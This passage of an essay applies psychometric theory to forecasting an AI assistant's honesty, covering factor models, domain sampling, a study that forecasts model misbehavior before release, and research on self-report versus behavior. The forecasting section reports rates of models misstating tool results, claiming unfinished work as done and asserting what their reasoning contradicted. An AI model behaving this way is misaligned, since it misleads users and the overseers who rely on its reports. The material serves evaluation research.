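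An instrumentalist can reasonably reply that we should use whichever weights have predicted best, but for a new kind of job there is no record to fit. Here the realist's hypothesis has a consequence that we can test. If only a single trait connects the responses, the best weights for predicting any further response have the same ratio. For truthfulness toward suppliers, which has a loading of 0.7, the best weights are 0.47 for the conversation record and 0.20 for the questionnaire. For another behavior with a loading of 0.35, they are 0.23 and 0.10. Both pairs have a ratio of about 2.4 to 1.

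If a tester found the same ratio in one job after another, that would be evidence of a common cause, and an instrumentalist could use the regularity but not explain it. If the questionnaire mattered most in some jobs and hardly at all in others, a single trait would look doubtful. In both cases the evidence would come from measuring behavior in several kinds of job, not from choosing to use a factor model.

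Van Bork and colleagues defend the causal reading against what they call descriptivism, the view that a factor merely summarizes what a set of scores have in common. They first argue that what the scores have in common can't cause them to share it. They discuss a study by Caspi and colleagues, who found that a general factor helped to account for the pattern among ten common mental disorders. If the factor is only a summary, the study found that the disorders tend to occur together, but if it is a cause, it explains why they do, and researchers can try to identify it.

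Their other two points are that factor analysis sets aside whatever is specific to each response, and that it looks for a variable that gives local independence, meaning that the responses are independent of one another once that variable is held fixed. Both steps make sense if the responses have a common cause. Someone who only wants to reduce many scores to a few could use principal component analysis, which summarizes all the variation and doesn't require local independence.

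This is a good argument against using factor analysis while claiming no interest in causes. It isn't evidence that a particular factor is a cause, and van Bork and colleagues agree. They want researchers to state the causal hypothesis openly so that others can refute it.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. By this standard, an honesty questionnaire is valid only if honesty exists and differences in honesty produce differences in the answers. If a general tendency to agree produces the differences instead, the questionnaire is not a valid test of honesty.

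This definition separates a test's validity from its ability to predict behavior. An invalid honesty questionnaire may still predict truthful negotiation if careful developers train their models to do well on both. A valid questionnaire may fail to predict it, because truthfulness in negotiation could have a loading of zero on the trait the questionnaire measures.

### What a good fit leaves open

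Researchers usually support the claim that a trait exists by showing that a latent variable model fits their data. Borsboom and colleagues themselves list several reasons why a good fit is not enough.

One comes from the Rasch model, a standard model for tests with right and wrong answers. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty:

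chance of a right answer = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

Wood showed in 1978 that if people toss coins and we count heads as right answers, the results fit this model perfectly, although there is no such thing as an ability to toss heads. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent in the formula is zero and the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. So the tosses look like the answers of people who all have the same ability, on items whose difficulty exactly matches it.

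The coin example is a weaker objection than it seems, because the tossers' totals differ only by chance. A second round of tosses would put them in a different order, and a tester would notice. The 2004 definition of validity also requires the attribute to vary. Model fit combined with stable differences between respondents is better evidence that a latent variable is real than fit alone.

A theorem by Suppes and Zanotti is a more serious objection. Suppose several assistants each take three pass-or-fail tests of honesty. Some latent variable will always give the three results local independence. We can construct one by sorting the assistants into eight groups, one for each possible pattern of passes and fails. Everyone within a group has the same results, so no correlation remains. Group membership therefore satisfies the formal condition without explaining the results. A factor model can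 fail to fit only because it adds restrictions, such as requiring a single number for each assistant that enters every equation in the same simple way.

Even with those restrictions, the data may not show whether the trait is continuous or a set of distinct types. The eight invented models that illustrated the one-factor equation had only two trait levels, +1 and −1, yet the correlation between their scores was exactly what a continuous trait would give. In general, a statistical model with k distinct types produces the same means, variances and correlations as one with k − 1 continuous factors. Borsboom and colleagues point out that, as far as the correlations go, the five broad dimensions of personality could therefore just as well be six types of person.

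The difference would affect the company's forecast. If honesty is a continuous trait, an assistant two standard deviations above average in honesty should, with the loading of 0.7, be 1.4 standard deviations above average in its dealings with suppliers. If there are only two types, no assistant's honesty is above +1, so the forecast can't exceed 0.7. A very good record would only make the company surer that it had the better type. A researcher may be able to tell which is true by looking beyond correlations, for instance at whether the scores form two clusters.

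Intervention is a stronger test of a common cause than how well a statistical model fits the data. Changing one response alone should change the others if the responses influence one another directly, but should leave them as they were if a common cause produces them all. Van Bork and colleagues regard this as a way to choose between the two explanations, though they warn that it is hard to know whether an intervention has changed the trait or only a response. Developers can alter a language model far more freely than psychologists can alter a person, but they face the same difficulty. If training a model to give honest answers about itself also makes it more truthful in conversation, the training may have changed one underlying trait, or the model may have begun to act on its description of itself.

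### What a researcher has to believe

In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, the philosopher of science Brian Hood (2008) accepts that realism plays a part in psychometrics but thinks Borsboom and colleagues require too much of it. He argues that researchers who choose a reflective model are putting forward a hypothesis, which they can do without believing in everything it mentions. They do have to think that evidence could count for or against the trait, or testing the model would be pointless. So the choice commits them to a view about what they can find out, not to the existence of the trait. Hood calls the thesis that their methods rest on such a commitment methodological realism.

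Hood treats prediction and estimation differently. A psychometrician can use a model to predict test answers and treat it as only a useful device. But when the psychometrician concludes from an intelligence test that one person is more intelligent than another, that conclusion presupposes a real dimension on which each has a position. Hood agrees with Borsboom and colleagues on this point.

Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, rejects even this, arguing that researchers can try to estimate an ability while remaining undecided about whether it exists, as long as they think it might. To accept a model, they need only believe that it is empirically adequate, or consistent with the observations.

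Peterson supports this with data from 1,200 people who answered questions about whether their work satisfied their needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships. One model uses twelve items, four for each need, and another keeps only two items for each. They score 0.946 and 0.998 respectively on a fit index where 1 is perfect and 0.9 is acceptable. Peterson says that the models exclude each other, so if the data justified believing that each was true, researchers would be justified in believing a contradiction. They can, however, believe that both models fit without contradicting themselves.

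The two models in Peterson's example are compatible. If the twelve-item model is true, so is the six-item one, because leaving out some questions doesn't change what causes the answers to the rest. The models conflict only if the items define the needs, which is the operationalist idea that the three-item argument defeats. Five factors and six types do conflict and would have been a better example. Even so, evidence can favor two rival hypotheses over a third without justifying belief in either, and Hood requires only that evidence could in principle support a claim about something unobservable. Peterson gets a contradiction by taking "justify" to mean that a justified belief must be true.

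Peterson's more modest claim, that one can use a model without believing it, still holds. But it doesn't help the company much, because several rival descriptions of the assistant fit the 3,000 conversations. Peterson accepts that researchers can't use fit to choose between rival models and have to turn to theory and practical considerations.

The realists have therefore shown at most that anyone who speaks of estimating an assistant's honesty presupposes that it has a true level of honesty. Forecasting its behavior doesn't presuppose this, so the company could stop calling its score an "estimate" and use it only as a tool for prediction, as an instrumentalist would. A critic who thinks that only a real trait can justify the forecast needs a further argument, such as the one from dispositions, which doesn't depend on test theory.

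### Differences between models and the behavior of one

Borsboom and colleagues argue that even if a factor found across many assistants is real and causes the differences between them, we can't conclude that it causes anything in a particular assistant, because the standard model only describes differences between respondents.

Their example is Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but intelligence is not one of the steps. "Intelligence" explains why Einstein gets more such items right than other people do. Similarly, if we traced how an assistant produced a true reply, we might or might not find a component that corresponds to honesty, and we can't tell which from a factor found across fifty assistants.

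For some properties, such as height, the effect is the same whether we compare two people or change one. Someone taller than Einstein could reach a higher shelf, and so could Einstein in platform shoes. Borsboom and colleagues see no reason to assume the same of psychological traits. They cite simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which individuals had different factor structures, some with one factor and others with two or more, yet a model with only one or two factors fitted the group as a whole very well.

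The invented figures below show how such a gap could mislead the company. They give the share of three assistants' replies to customers and to suppliers that were truthful, first with their usual instructions and then with an added instruction to put the customer first.

| Assistant | Customers, usual instructions | Suppliers, usual instructions | Customers, "customer first" | Suppliers, "customer first" |
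| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| B | 94% | 88% | 96% | 80% |
| C | 98% | 96% | 100% | 88% |

Under either set of instructions, the assistants that are more truthful to customers are also more truthful to suppliers, and a single honesty factor fits perfectly. Each extra percentage point of truthfulness to customers goes with two extra points to suppliers. If a company adds the instruction to assistant B and sees its truthfulness to customers rise from 94% to 96%, it might therefore expect 92% with suppliers, but it would get 80%. The factor ranks the three assistants correctly, so it would help the company choose one, but it wrongly predicts the effect of changing the assistant the company already has.

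*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) summarizes an objection Weinberger made that year. If a trait is a cause in a population, Weinberger argues, it must be a cause in some part of that population, and therefore in at least one individual. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores would then have to accept that, for at least one person, changing that person's intelligence would change their score.

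Borsboom grants that this is plausible in practice but denies that it follows. A position on a latent variable is only a position relative to other people. Vincenzo Nibali won the 2014 Tour de France and would not have got the yellow jersey if he had finished second. But he could have finished second without riding any slower, if someone else had ridden faster. Similarly, saying that an assistant is one standard deviation above average in honesty means only that it is more honest than about 84% of assistants, if honesty is normally distributed. If other developers improved their models until the average rose by one standard deviation, this assistant's level would fall from 1 to 0 without any change to its weights. Its forecast for suppliers would fall from 0.7 above average to average, though it would write the same e-mails as before.

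Borsboom finds this reading neither plausible nor sensible, and thinks it can't support much of what psychologists do with traits, such as looking for the neural basis of personality. But the reply shows that the step to the individual is an assumption the fitted model doesn't contain.

A relative score is of limited use to a buyer because suppliers care how often the assistant lies, not how it ranks against other assistants. Suppose the standard deviation of the lying rate across assistants is ten percentage points. An assistant whose lying rate is 0.7 standard deviations below average lies in 3% of negotiations if the average rate is 10%, and in 33% if the average rate is 40%.

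Even a lying rate for assistants of a certain honesty level is ambiguous. Suppose that assistants at this level lie in 10% of negotiations. Each assistant might lie one time in ten, or one assistant in ten might always lie while the rest never do. The factor model fits equally well either way. Borsboom and colleagues say nobody can test which is right for people, because that would mean giving the same person the same item many times and wiping their memory in between.

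With a language model, a tester can do almost exactly that. Unless the product stores notes between conversations, each new conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of the last, so the tester can send the assistant the same supplier's e-mail twenty times. An assistant that lies one time in ten has only about a 12% chance of telling the truth in all twenty replies, while one that always lies will do so in the first. From a few hundred runs, the tester could fairly estimate how often this assistant lies in reply to this e-mail, without comparing it with other assistants or assuming anything about a trait. The estimate would hold for that e-mail with those instructions, provided the assistant responds to it as it would to a real one, but it might not hold for the next supplier's e-mail, which will be different.

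## Forecasting by sampling from a defined set of situations

The company could forecast how the assistant will answer future e-mails from suppliers by defining a set of e-mails, running the assistant on a random sample of them and reporting the share of replies that contain a lie. It would need no theory of what makes the assistant honest, just as a pollster who interviews 1,000 voters can forecast an election without a theory of why people vote as they do. This method is the best alternative to trait realism, because it gives an instrumentalist a reason to expect a score to hold for cases nobody has examined.

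### The average over a domain

Test theorists call such a set a domain. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, treats a test as a sample from a domain that contains every question of a certain kind, including those nobody has written. A respondent's domain score is the average they would get on all of them. Nobody can take an endless test, but scores on longer and longer tests from the domain would approach that average. McDonald therefore sees the quantity a test estimates as the limit of a series of observations that is possible in principle, not as something hidden behind the answers.

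The realist objection to operationalism does not apply to domain scores, because a tester can be wrong about a domain score and two different samples can estimate the same one.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in 1972, is a method for working out how well a finite test estimates the domain score. In its simplest form it splits each score into four parts:

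score = overall average + effect of the situation + effect of the respondent + remainder

The remainder covers whatever is specific to one respondent in one situation, such as an assistant that is usually truthful but misstates delivery dates. The tester first runs a study to estimate how much each part varies, then uses those estimates to decide how long the real test should be.

Suppose testers rate the truthfulness of several assistants from 0 to 100 in the same situations. The variance in ratings is 4 between assistants, 18 between situations and 36 for the remainder. If the tester only wants to rank the assistants, it doesn't matter whether the situations were easy, because every assistant faced the same ones. The reliability of the ranking is 4 / (4 + 36/n) for n situations, which is 0.5 for nine situations and 0.8 for 36. If the tester wants to know how truthful one assistant is over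 the whole domain, drawing easy situations by chance also adds error, so the reliability is 4 / (4 + 54/n), or 0.4 for nine situations and 0.73 for 36. Suppliers care about the second question, so the company needs the longer test.

This calculation assumes that every situation is equally good at telling assistants apart. McDonald prefers a coefficient called omega, which allows the loadings to differ. Omega is the squared correlation between the average score on the test and the domain score:

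omega = (average loading)² / [(average loading)² + (average error variance) / n]

The conversation record and the questionnaire had loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, so the average loading is 0.7 and the average error variance is 0.5. With only these two measures, omega is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.5/2), or 0.66. With ten measures that had the same average loading and error variance, it would be 0.91. Omega makes sense only if a one-factor model fits the measures, so McDonald uses the same equation as the realists but gives the factor a different meaning.

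### A common property or a common cause

For McDonald, the factor is what the questions have in common as questions of one kind, not something that produces the answers. His evidence is how researchers lengthen a test. To a pair of items about feeling tense and being even-tempered, they would add "I feel I am capable of coping with most of my problems" but not "I really like most people I meet", and they would choose by considering what the sentences mean. Believing that anxiety was a particular process in the cortex would not help them write the next question, because people can't report on that process. McDonald adds that he knows of no researcher who claims to have found a measurable cause that turned out to be the common factor of a test.

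The same holds for honesty. A tester can decide whether a new situation belongs in the set by checking whether it offers an opportunity to lie, without having an opinion about the model's weights. But how people group things doesn't settle what those things have in common. People identified gold by its color and weight long before chemists could explain why those properties go together.

Markus and Borsboom (2013), in *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes*, consider two arguments that one quantity can't be both a domain score and a common cause. One is McDonald's point that domains give better guidance for writing items. The other is that it would be circular to say that a score defined by a set of behaviors causes those behaviors. The reason, according to Wijsen (2021) in *Characterizations of Psychometrics*, is that we must be able to identify a cause separately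 from its effects, and a total is not distinct from the items that make it up.

Markus and Borsboom think that both arguments need qualification and that domain theory itself seems to rely on unstated causal relations. They describe three ways to combine the two views:

- Researchers can use a causal structure to define the domain, so that it contains the situations in which that structure operates.
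- They can define the domain first and then investigate whether a causal structure explains why behavior across it is so uniform.
- They can treat the domain score as linked to an existing attribute that they are able to measure only indirectly.

The first would help the company most, because defining the domain by a mechanism would settle whether it includes negotiations. But somebody would have to find the mechanism. The second lets the company start sampling now and leave the question of causes for later.

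### A rate without a cause

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti supports the instrumentalist further. Suppose the company thinks that the order of the assistant's replies carries no information. It considers "lie, truth, truth" exactly as probable as "truth, truth, lie", and the same goes for every reordering of any longer sequence. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. De Finetti proved that if the sequence could continue indefinitely, the company's probabilities must have this form:

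P(a particular sequence of n replies with k lies) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here θ is a rate between 0 and 1, and F is the company's probability distribution over the possible rates. The company must reason as if the assistant had some unknown lying rate and each reply were an independent draw at that rate. This latent variable follows from assuming only that the order of the replies doesn't matter. It is the share of lies that the sequence would approach in the long run, and the theorem doesn't identify what produces them.

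For example, suppose the company thinks it equally likely that its assistant never lies and that it lies in 10% of replies. The probability of a lie followed by a true reply is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and so is the probability of a true reply followed by a lie. Yet the company doesn't regard the replies as independent. It gives the first reply a 5% chance of being a lie, but would give the second a 10% chance if the first were a lie.

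So a forecaster's use of a latent quantity is not evidence that the model has a real trait. However, exchangeability is a judgment about which replies belong together, and the theorem doesn't supply that judgment. A company might regard its customer conversations as exchangeable with one another, and its supplier e-mails likewise, without being willing to mix the two. It then has two unknown rates, and if it thinks they are unrelated, no number of clean customer conversations will change its forecast for suppliers. If it instead treats all the replies as one sequence, it has assumed that the model behaves the same way with customers and suppliers, which is what it wanted to find out.

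### No lies in 3,000 conversations

Suppose the assistant has had a million conversations with real customers. The company draws 3,000 of them at random, and the reviewers find no lies. If the assistant lied in a share p of the million, the chance of finding no lies in the sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the assistant lied in no more than about 0.1% of the conversations. That still allows for lies in up to about 1,000 of the million.

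The random draw justifies the bound without any appeal to a trait. But the bound depends on how many lies the reviewers catch. If they miss half, it doubles to about 0.2%.

The bound also applies only to the million conversations as a whole, and the lying rate may be much higher in some kinds of conversation. Suppose 1% of the conversations are disputes about refunds. The sample will contain about 30 of them, and if none contains a lie, we can conclude only that the lying rate in refund disputes is below about 10%. An assistant that lied in one in twenty refund disputes would tell 500 lies in the million conversations and still be well within the overall bound.

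The sample contains no negotiations with suppliers. The chance of a clean record in them is therefore (1 − p)⁰, which is 1 for any lying rate p. An assistant that lied to every supplier would have the same clean record with customers, so the 3,000 conversations put no bound on its lying rate in negotiations.

### Simulating a release

A developer about to release a new model faces a version of this problem, because nobody has used the model yet. For the 2026 study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model judged whether each reply fell into any of 20 categories of misbehavior, and the share that did was the forecast. After the release, the researchers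 had the new model's real conversations judged the same way and compared the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and scored forecasts for the last three. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, were a stricter test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates. However, they had improved the method after the release. Across the 60 pairs of release and category, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others. A forecaster who knew only which kinds are common would also score well, so comparisons with simpler forecasts are more informative.

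The first of these used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's name for real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers could compare it with the simulation in nine categories of prohibited content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation also came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates in six of the nine categories. Williams and colleagues don't count this last result as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

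The second simple forecast was that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. Simulation was therefore most useful where the two models differed substantially, but the developer doesn't know in advance which categories those are.

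Six of the categories concern honesty. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
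| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, because the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. In the fourth row, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth. The last row has the largest error, a factor of 21.

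Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, false reports about tools also became three times as common, while false claims about background work became half as common. A single honesty trait might still contribute to both, but a tester who knew only whether the newer model was more or less honest overall could not have predicted both changes. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of each without assuming any relationship between them.

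Because the prompts came from ordinary use, a detector flagged the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, roughly 5% of the time. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all use through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. A purchasing agent would normally run through the API, so even an accurate forecast from this sample would not cover it.

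### When the model uses tools

Williams and colleagues tested whether the errors came from changes in users between releases or from differences between the simulation and the real product. To do this, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained, so changes in users had not caused them. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the product, and say they have since fixed it.

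Forecasting is harder when a model can use tools as well as write. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and servers at that moment. Developers often can't recreate that state, and they can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

To solve this, the researchers had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and network services that it could read but not change. A judge model then had to tell the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it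 had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

This shows that the simulated sessions look real to one judge, but not that they produce the right rate of misbehavior. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the simulated rates were similar to the real ones, but the researchers had not yet checked their forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, against its real use. For a purchasing agent, the most important "tool" to simulate is the supplier who answers its e-mails. A simulated supplier who never checks a claim about a rival offer might make lying look more or less profitable than it is.

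### Where sampling fails

The method depends on knowing what belongs to the domain. OpenAI can tell from its records whether a conversation took place on ChatGPT during those weeks, but there is no comparable rule for deciding which situations call for honesty. McDonald warns that researchers often can't say what would make a new question part of their domain, and that some domains run out of questions. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies ends after nine. He also suspects that test writers tend to write their best questions first, so the later ones belong less clearly to the domain.

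A finite test may also fit into more than one domain. McDonald imagines extending an anxiety questionnaire with items like "I feel anxious when I am alone" or items like "I feel anxious when I am in a crowd". A researcher who examined the individual items would find that a second factor, extraversion, affects answers to the two sets in opposite ways, even though both sets might seem to measure the same anxiety. Similarly, the company could extend its 3,000 conversations with situations in which a lie would benefit the customer or ones in which it would benefit the company. An assistant that always takes its employer's side would do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

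Sampling can miss rare events even in a well-defined domain. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They suggest oversampling situations in which misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but this works only if somebody can identify those situations and the old conversations include some of them.

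Finally, people may come to use a model differently. To test how much the source of the situations matters, the researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The old public data were therefore still useful, but only the developer has the best evidence. For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within a single release than they changed from one release to the next, although updates to the product's instructions may explain part of this.

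### Adjusting for a new mix of situations

If only the mix of situations changes, there is a simple correction. The tester sorts the situations into types, measures the rate in each, and weights it by how common the type will be in the new job:

new rate = sum over situation types of (old rate in the type × new share of the type)

Suppose an assistant's customer conversations fall into three types.

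| Type | Share of old job | Lying rate | Share of new job | Contribution to new rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product questions | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Refunds | 15% | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Complaints | 5% | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |

This assistant lies in 0.43% of conversations in the old job and would lie in 2.32% in the new one, more than five times as often.

The same shift makes a clean record weaker evidence about the new job. If the 3,000 conversations without a lie had the old mix, only 150 were complaints. An assistant that lies in 2% of complaints and nowhere else has about a 5% chance of handling all 150 without lying. In the new job it would lie in 1% of conversations, so the company's upper bound on the rate of lying rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

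The formula works only if the tester has sampled every type. Suppose 90% of the new job consists of negotiations with suppliers, which the tester never sampled, and the rest has the old mix. The old mix contributes 0.04%, and negotiations contribute 0.9 times an unknown rate, so the new rate could be anything from 0.04% to 90.04%.

It also assumes that the rate within each type stays the same. *Intervention*, a chapter of a textbook on evaluating AI systems, distinguishes a change in the mix of situations from a change in how the model behaves in a given situation. Reweighting can correct only for the first. A purchasing agent would get new standing instructions, which can change how the model answers even familiar questions.

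Applying the old rate for a type of conversation to the new job assumes that whatever causes false statements in that type will be present to the same degree. Suppose the assistant's false statements about refunds mostly occur when a slow database fails to return the customer's order and the assistant makes up the details. If the new job comes with a faster database, the 1% rate will fall, although the conversations are still about refunds. Narrower types, such as refund requests for which the database returned nothing, make the assumption safer, but they leave fewer sampled conversations in each type and so a looser bound.

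Even so, the company assumes much less than a trait realist does. The three rates in the table could have three unrelated causes, and the formula would still work as long as each cause stayed in place. If the realist's single trait exists and the company knows how strongly it affects negotiations, the company can estimate the missing rate from the rates it has measured. Without such a link, it has to sample negotiations.

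## Whether models' answers about themselves predict what they do

Researchers have measured the correlation between models' answers about themselves and their behavior for dozens of models, and it is usually close to zero. If assistants that describe themselves as honest also behaved honestly, the company could learn much of what it needs from a few hundred questions, which would take far less time than sampling negotiations and checking the replies. An instrumentalist would need only the correlation, and a realist could treat it as a first sign of a trait behind both the answers and the behavior. A better questionnaire might fix the problem or make no difference, depending on why the correlation is so low.

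### The favorable case

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025) report the best result for questionnaires in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating and Shaping Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). According to Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, they presented questionnaire items more than half a million times. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, the trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. When the researchers described a personality in the prompt, the text the model wrote also changed in the expected direction.

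Their evidence of validity is that the scores agree with other measures of the same traits, which psychologists call convergent validity, and that a prompted personality shows up in the model's writing. A questionnaire that failed both tests would be useless. But neither test shows whether an assistant's score predicts its behavior when no personality is prompted, which is what a company using it that way wants to know.

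Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that they created a sample of respondents by adding persona descriptions to the prompt, and that the test was reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models. These descriptions make the result harder to interpret. Suppose a tester tells one copy of an assistant that it is a shy librarian and another that it is an outgoing salesman. The salesman will score higher on extraversion and write livelier e-mails because of what the tester wrote. This shows that a model can carry a described character from one kind of text into another. It doesn't show that the assistant has a character of its own when nobody has described one.

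### Scores against behavior

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers about themselves with their behavior. They gave 18 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, and gave the 12 trained to follow instructions five tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing the rewards on good cards against the penalties on bad ones. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees a user's conflicting opinion and answers again. Two tasks test the model's honesty about what it knows by checking whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same on review. The fifth task measures social bias.

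Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reversed links could still help predict behavior if they were consistent, but the direction varied with the trait, the task and the model. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

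Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The questionnaire answers then reliably showed which models had received that instruction, but how sycophantic the models were did not. The result was similar when they told models to be self-controlled and measured risk-taking. So we can't predict how a persona will affect a model's other behavior from how it changes what the model writes about itself.

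This study mostly looks for links between answers and behavior within each model, as the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the randomness of its output vary. A company choosing an assistant cares more about differences between models, which Jung and colleagues examined. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then a practical task on each topic. The models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical, and advised people on moral dilemmas.

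Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as psychological theory predicts. The correlation between sexism and racism scores, for example, was 0.47. But the scores had weak or negative correlations with behavior in the practical tasks. This comparison covers 16 of the 17 models, because one didn't follow the task instructions well enough. For sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity, which the researchers count as a stereotype that can hurt a job candidate. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, whereas a request for a letter doesn't. The same may be true of a blunt statement about honesty, such as "I never deceive anyone." The study used only one practical task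 per questionnaire, and other tasks might have given different results.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, brought the comparison closer to everyday use with 104 real queries, each with five plausible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how well each reply matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality, so researchers could label a reply as typical of, say, agreeable people. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight openly available models was to produce each reply, and used these probabilities to rank ten values and five personality traits for each model.

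Two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, as did two about personality, with a correlation of 0.77. Rankings based on the probabilities models assigned to ready-made replies agreed much less with the questionnaires, with correlations of only 0.28 and 0.31 for values and 0.11 and 0.26 for personality. Among people, the questionnaires did help predict which replies someone would identify with, so the replies and the questionnaires are not simply about different things. However, the probability a model assigns to a reply is not the same as its behavior in free conversation.

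### A test for response bias

Questionnaires can agree with one another and still fail to predict behavior if the form of the items, and not a trait, drives the answers. Meyer and colleagues built a test for this on the equation described earlier, which separates trait from response bias. For a scale whose midpoint is 3, it is

answer = 3 + key × (trait − 3) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for forward items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for reverse items. When a tester averages over many items, the noise largely cancels out:

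forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 6 − trait + bias

Suppose an assistant averages 4.2 on forward honesty items, such as "I tell the truth even when it costs me", and 3.8 on reverse items, such as "I bend the facts to get my way". Solving the two equations gives

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2

bias = (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0

The assistant scores barely above the midpoint on honesty, and its answers lean one point toward agreement. A tester who used only the forward items would give it 4.2 and call it honest, while one who used only the reverse items would reverse the scale, get 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, and call it rather dishonest. The gap between these two scores is always twice the bias.

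The test correlates forward means with reverse means across many respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both means rise and fall together. On all five personality dimensions, the correlation was negative for people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positive for the 56 models (0.61 to 0.81).

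The same correlation gives the share of the variation that comes from bias. The covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If the noise is negligible and the trait and bias are independent, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation, and rearranging gives

share due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

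For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.68 for models and −0.82 for people, so bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. The same calculation for all five dimensions gives the ranges stated earlier, 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

Bias also explains why questionnaires can look reliable. Testers usually check whether answers to the items on a scale are consistent with each other, and when the items all point the same way, they will be if every model leans toward one end. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, models' answers were less consistent when the share of reverse items was larger (a correlation of −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse items, a standard reliability coefficient reached 0.85 to 0.96, which testers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about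 zero.

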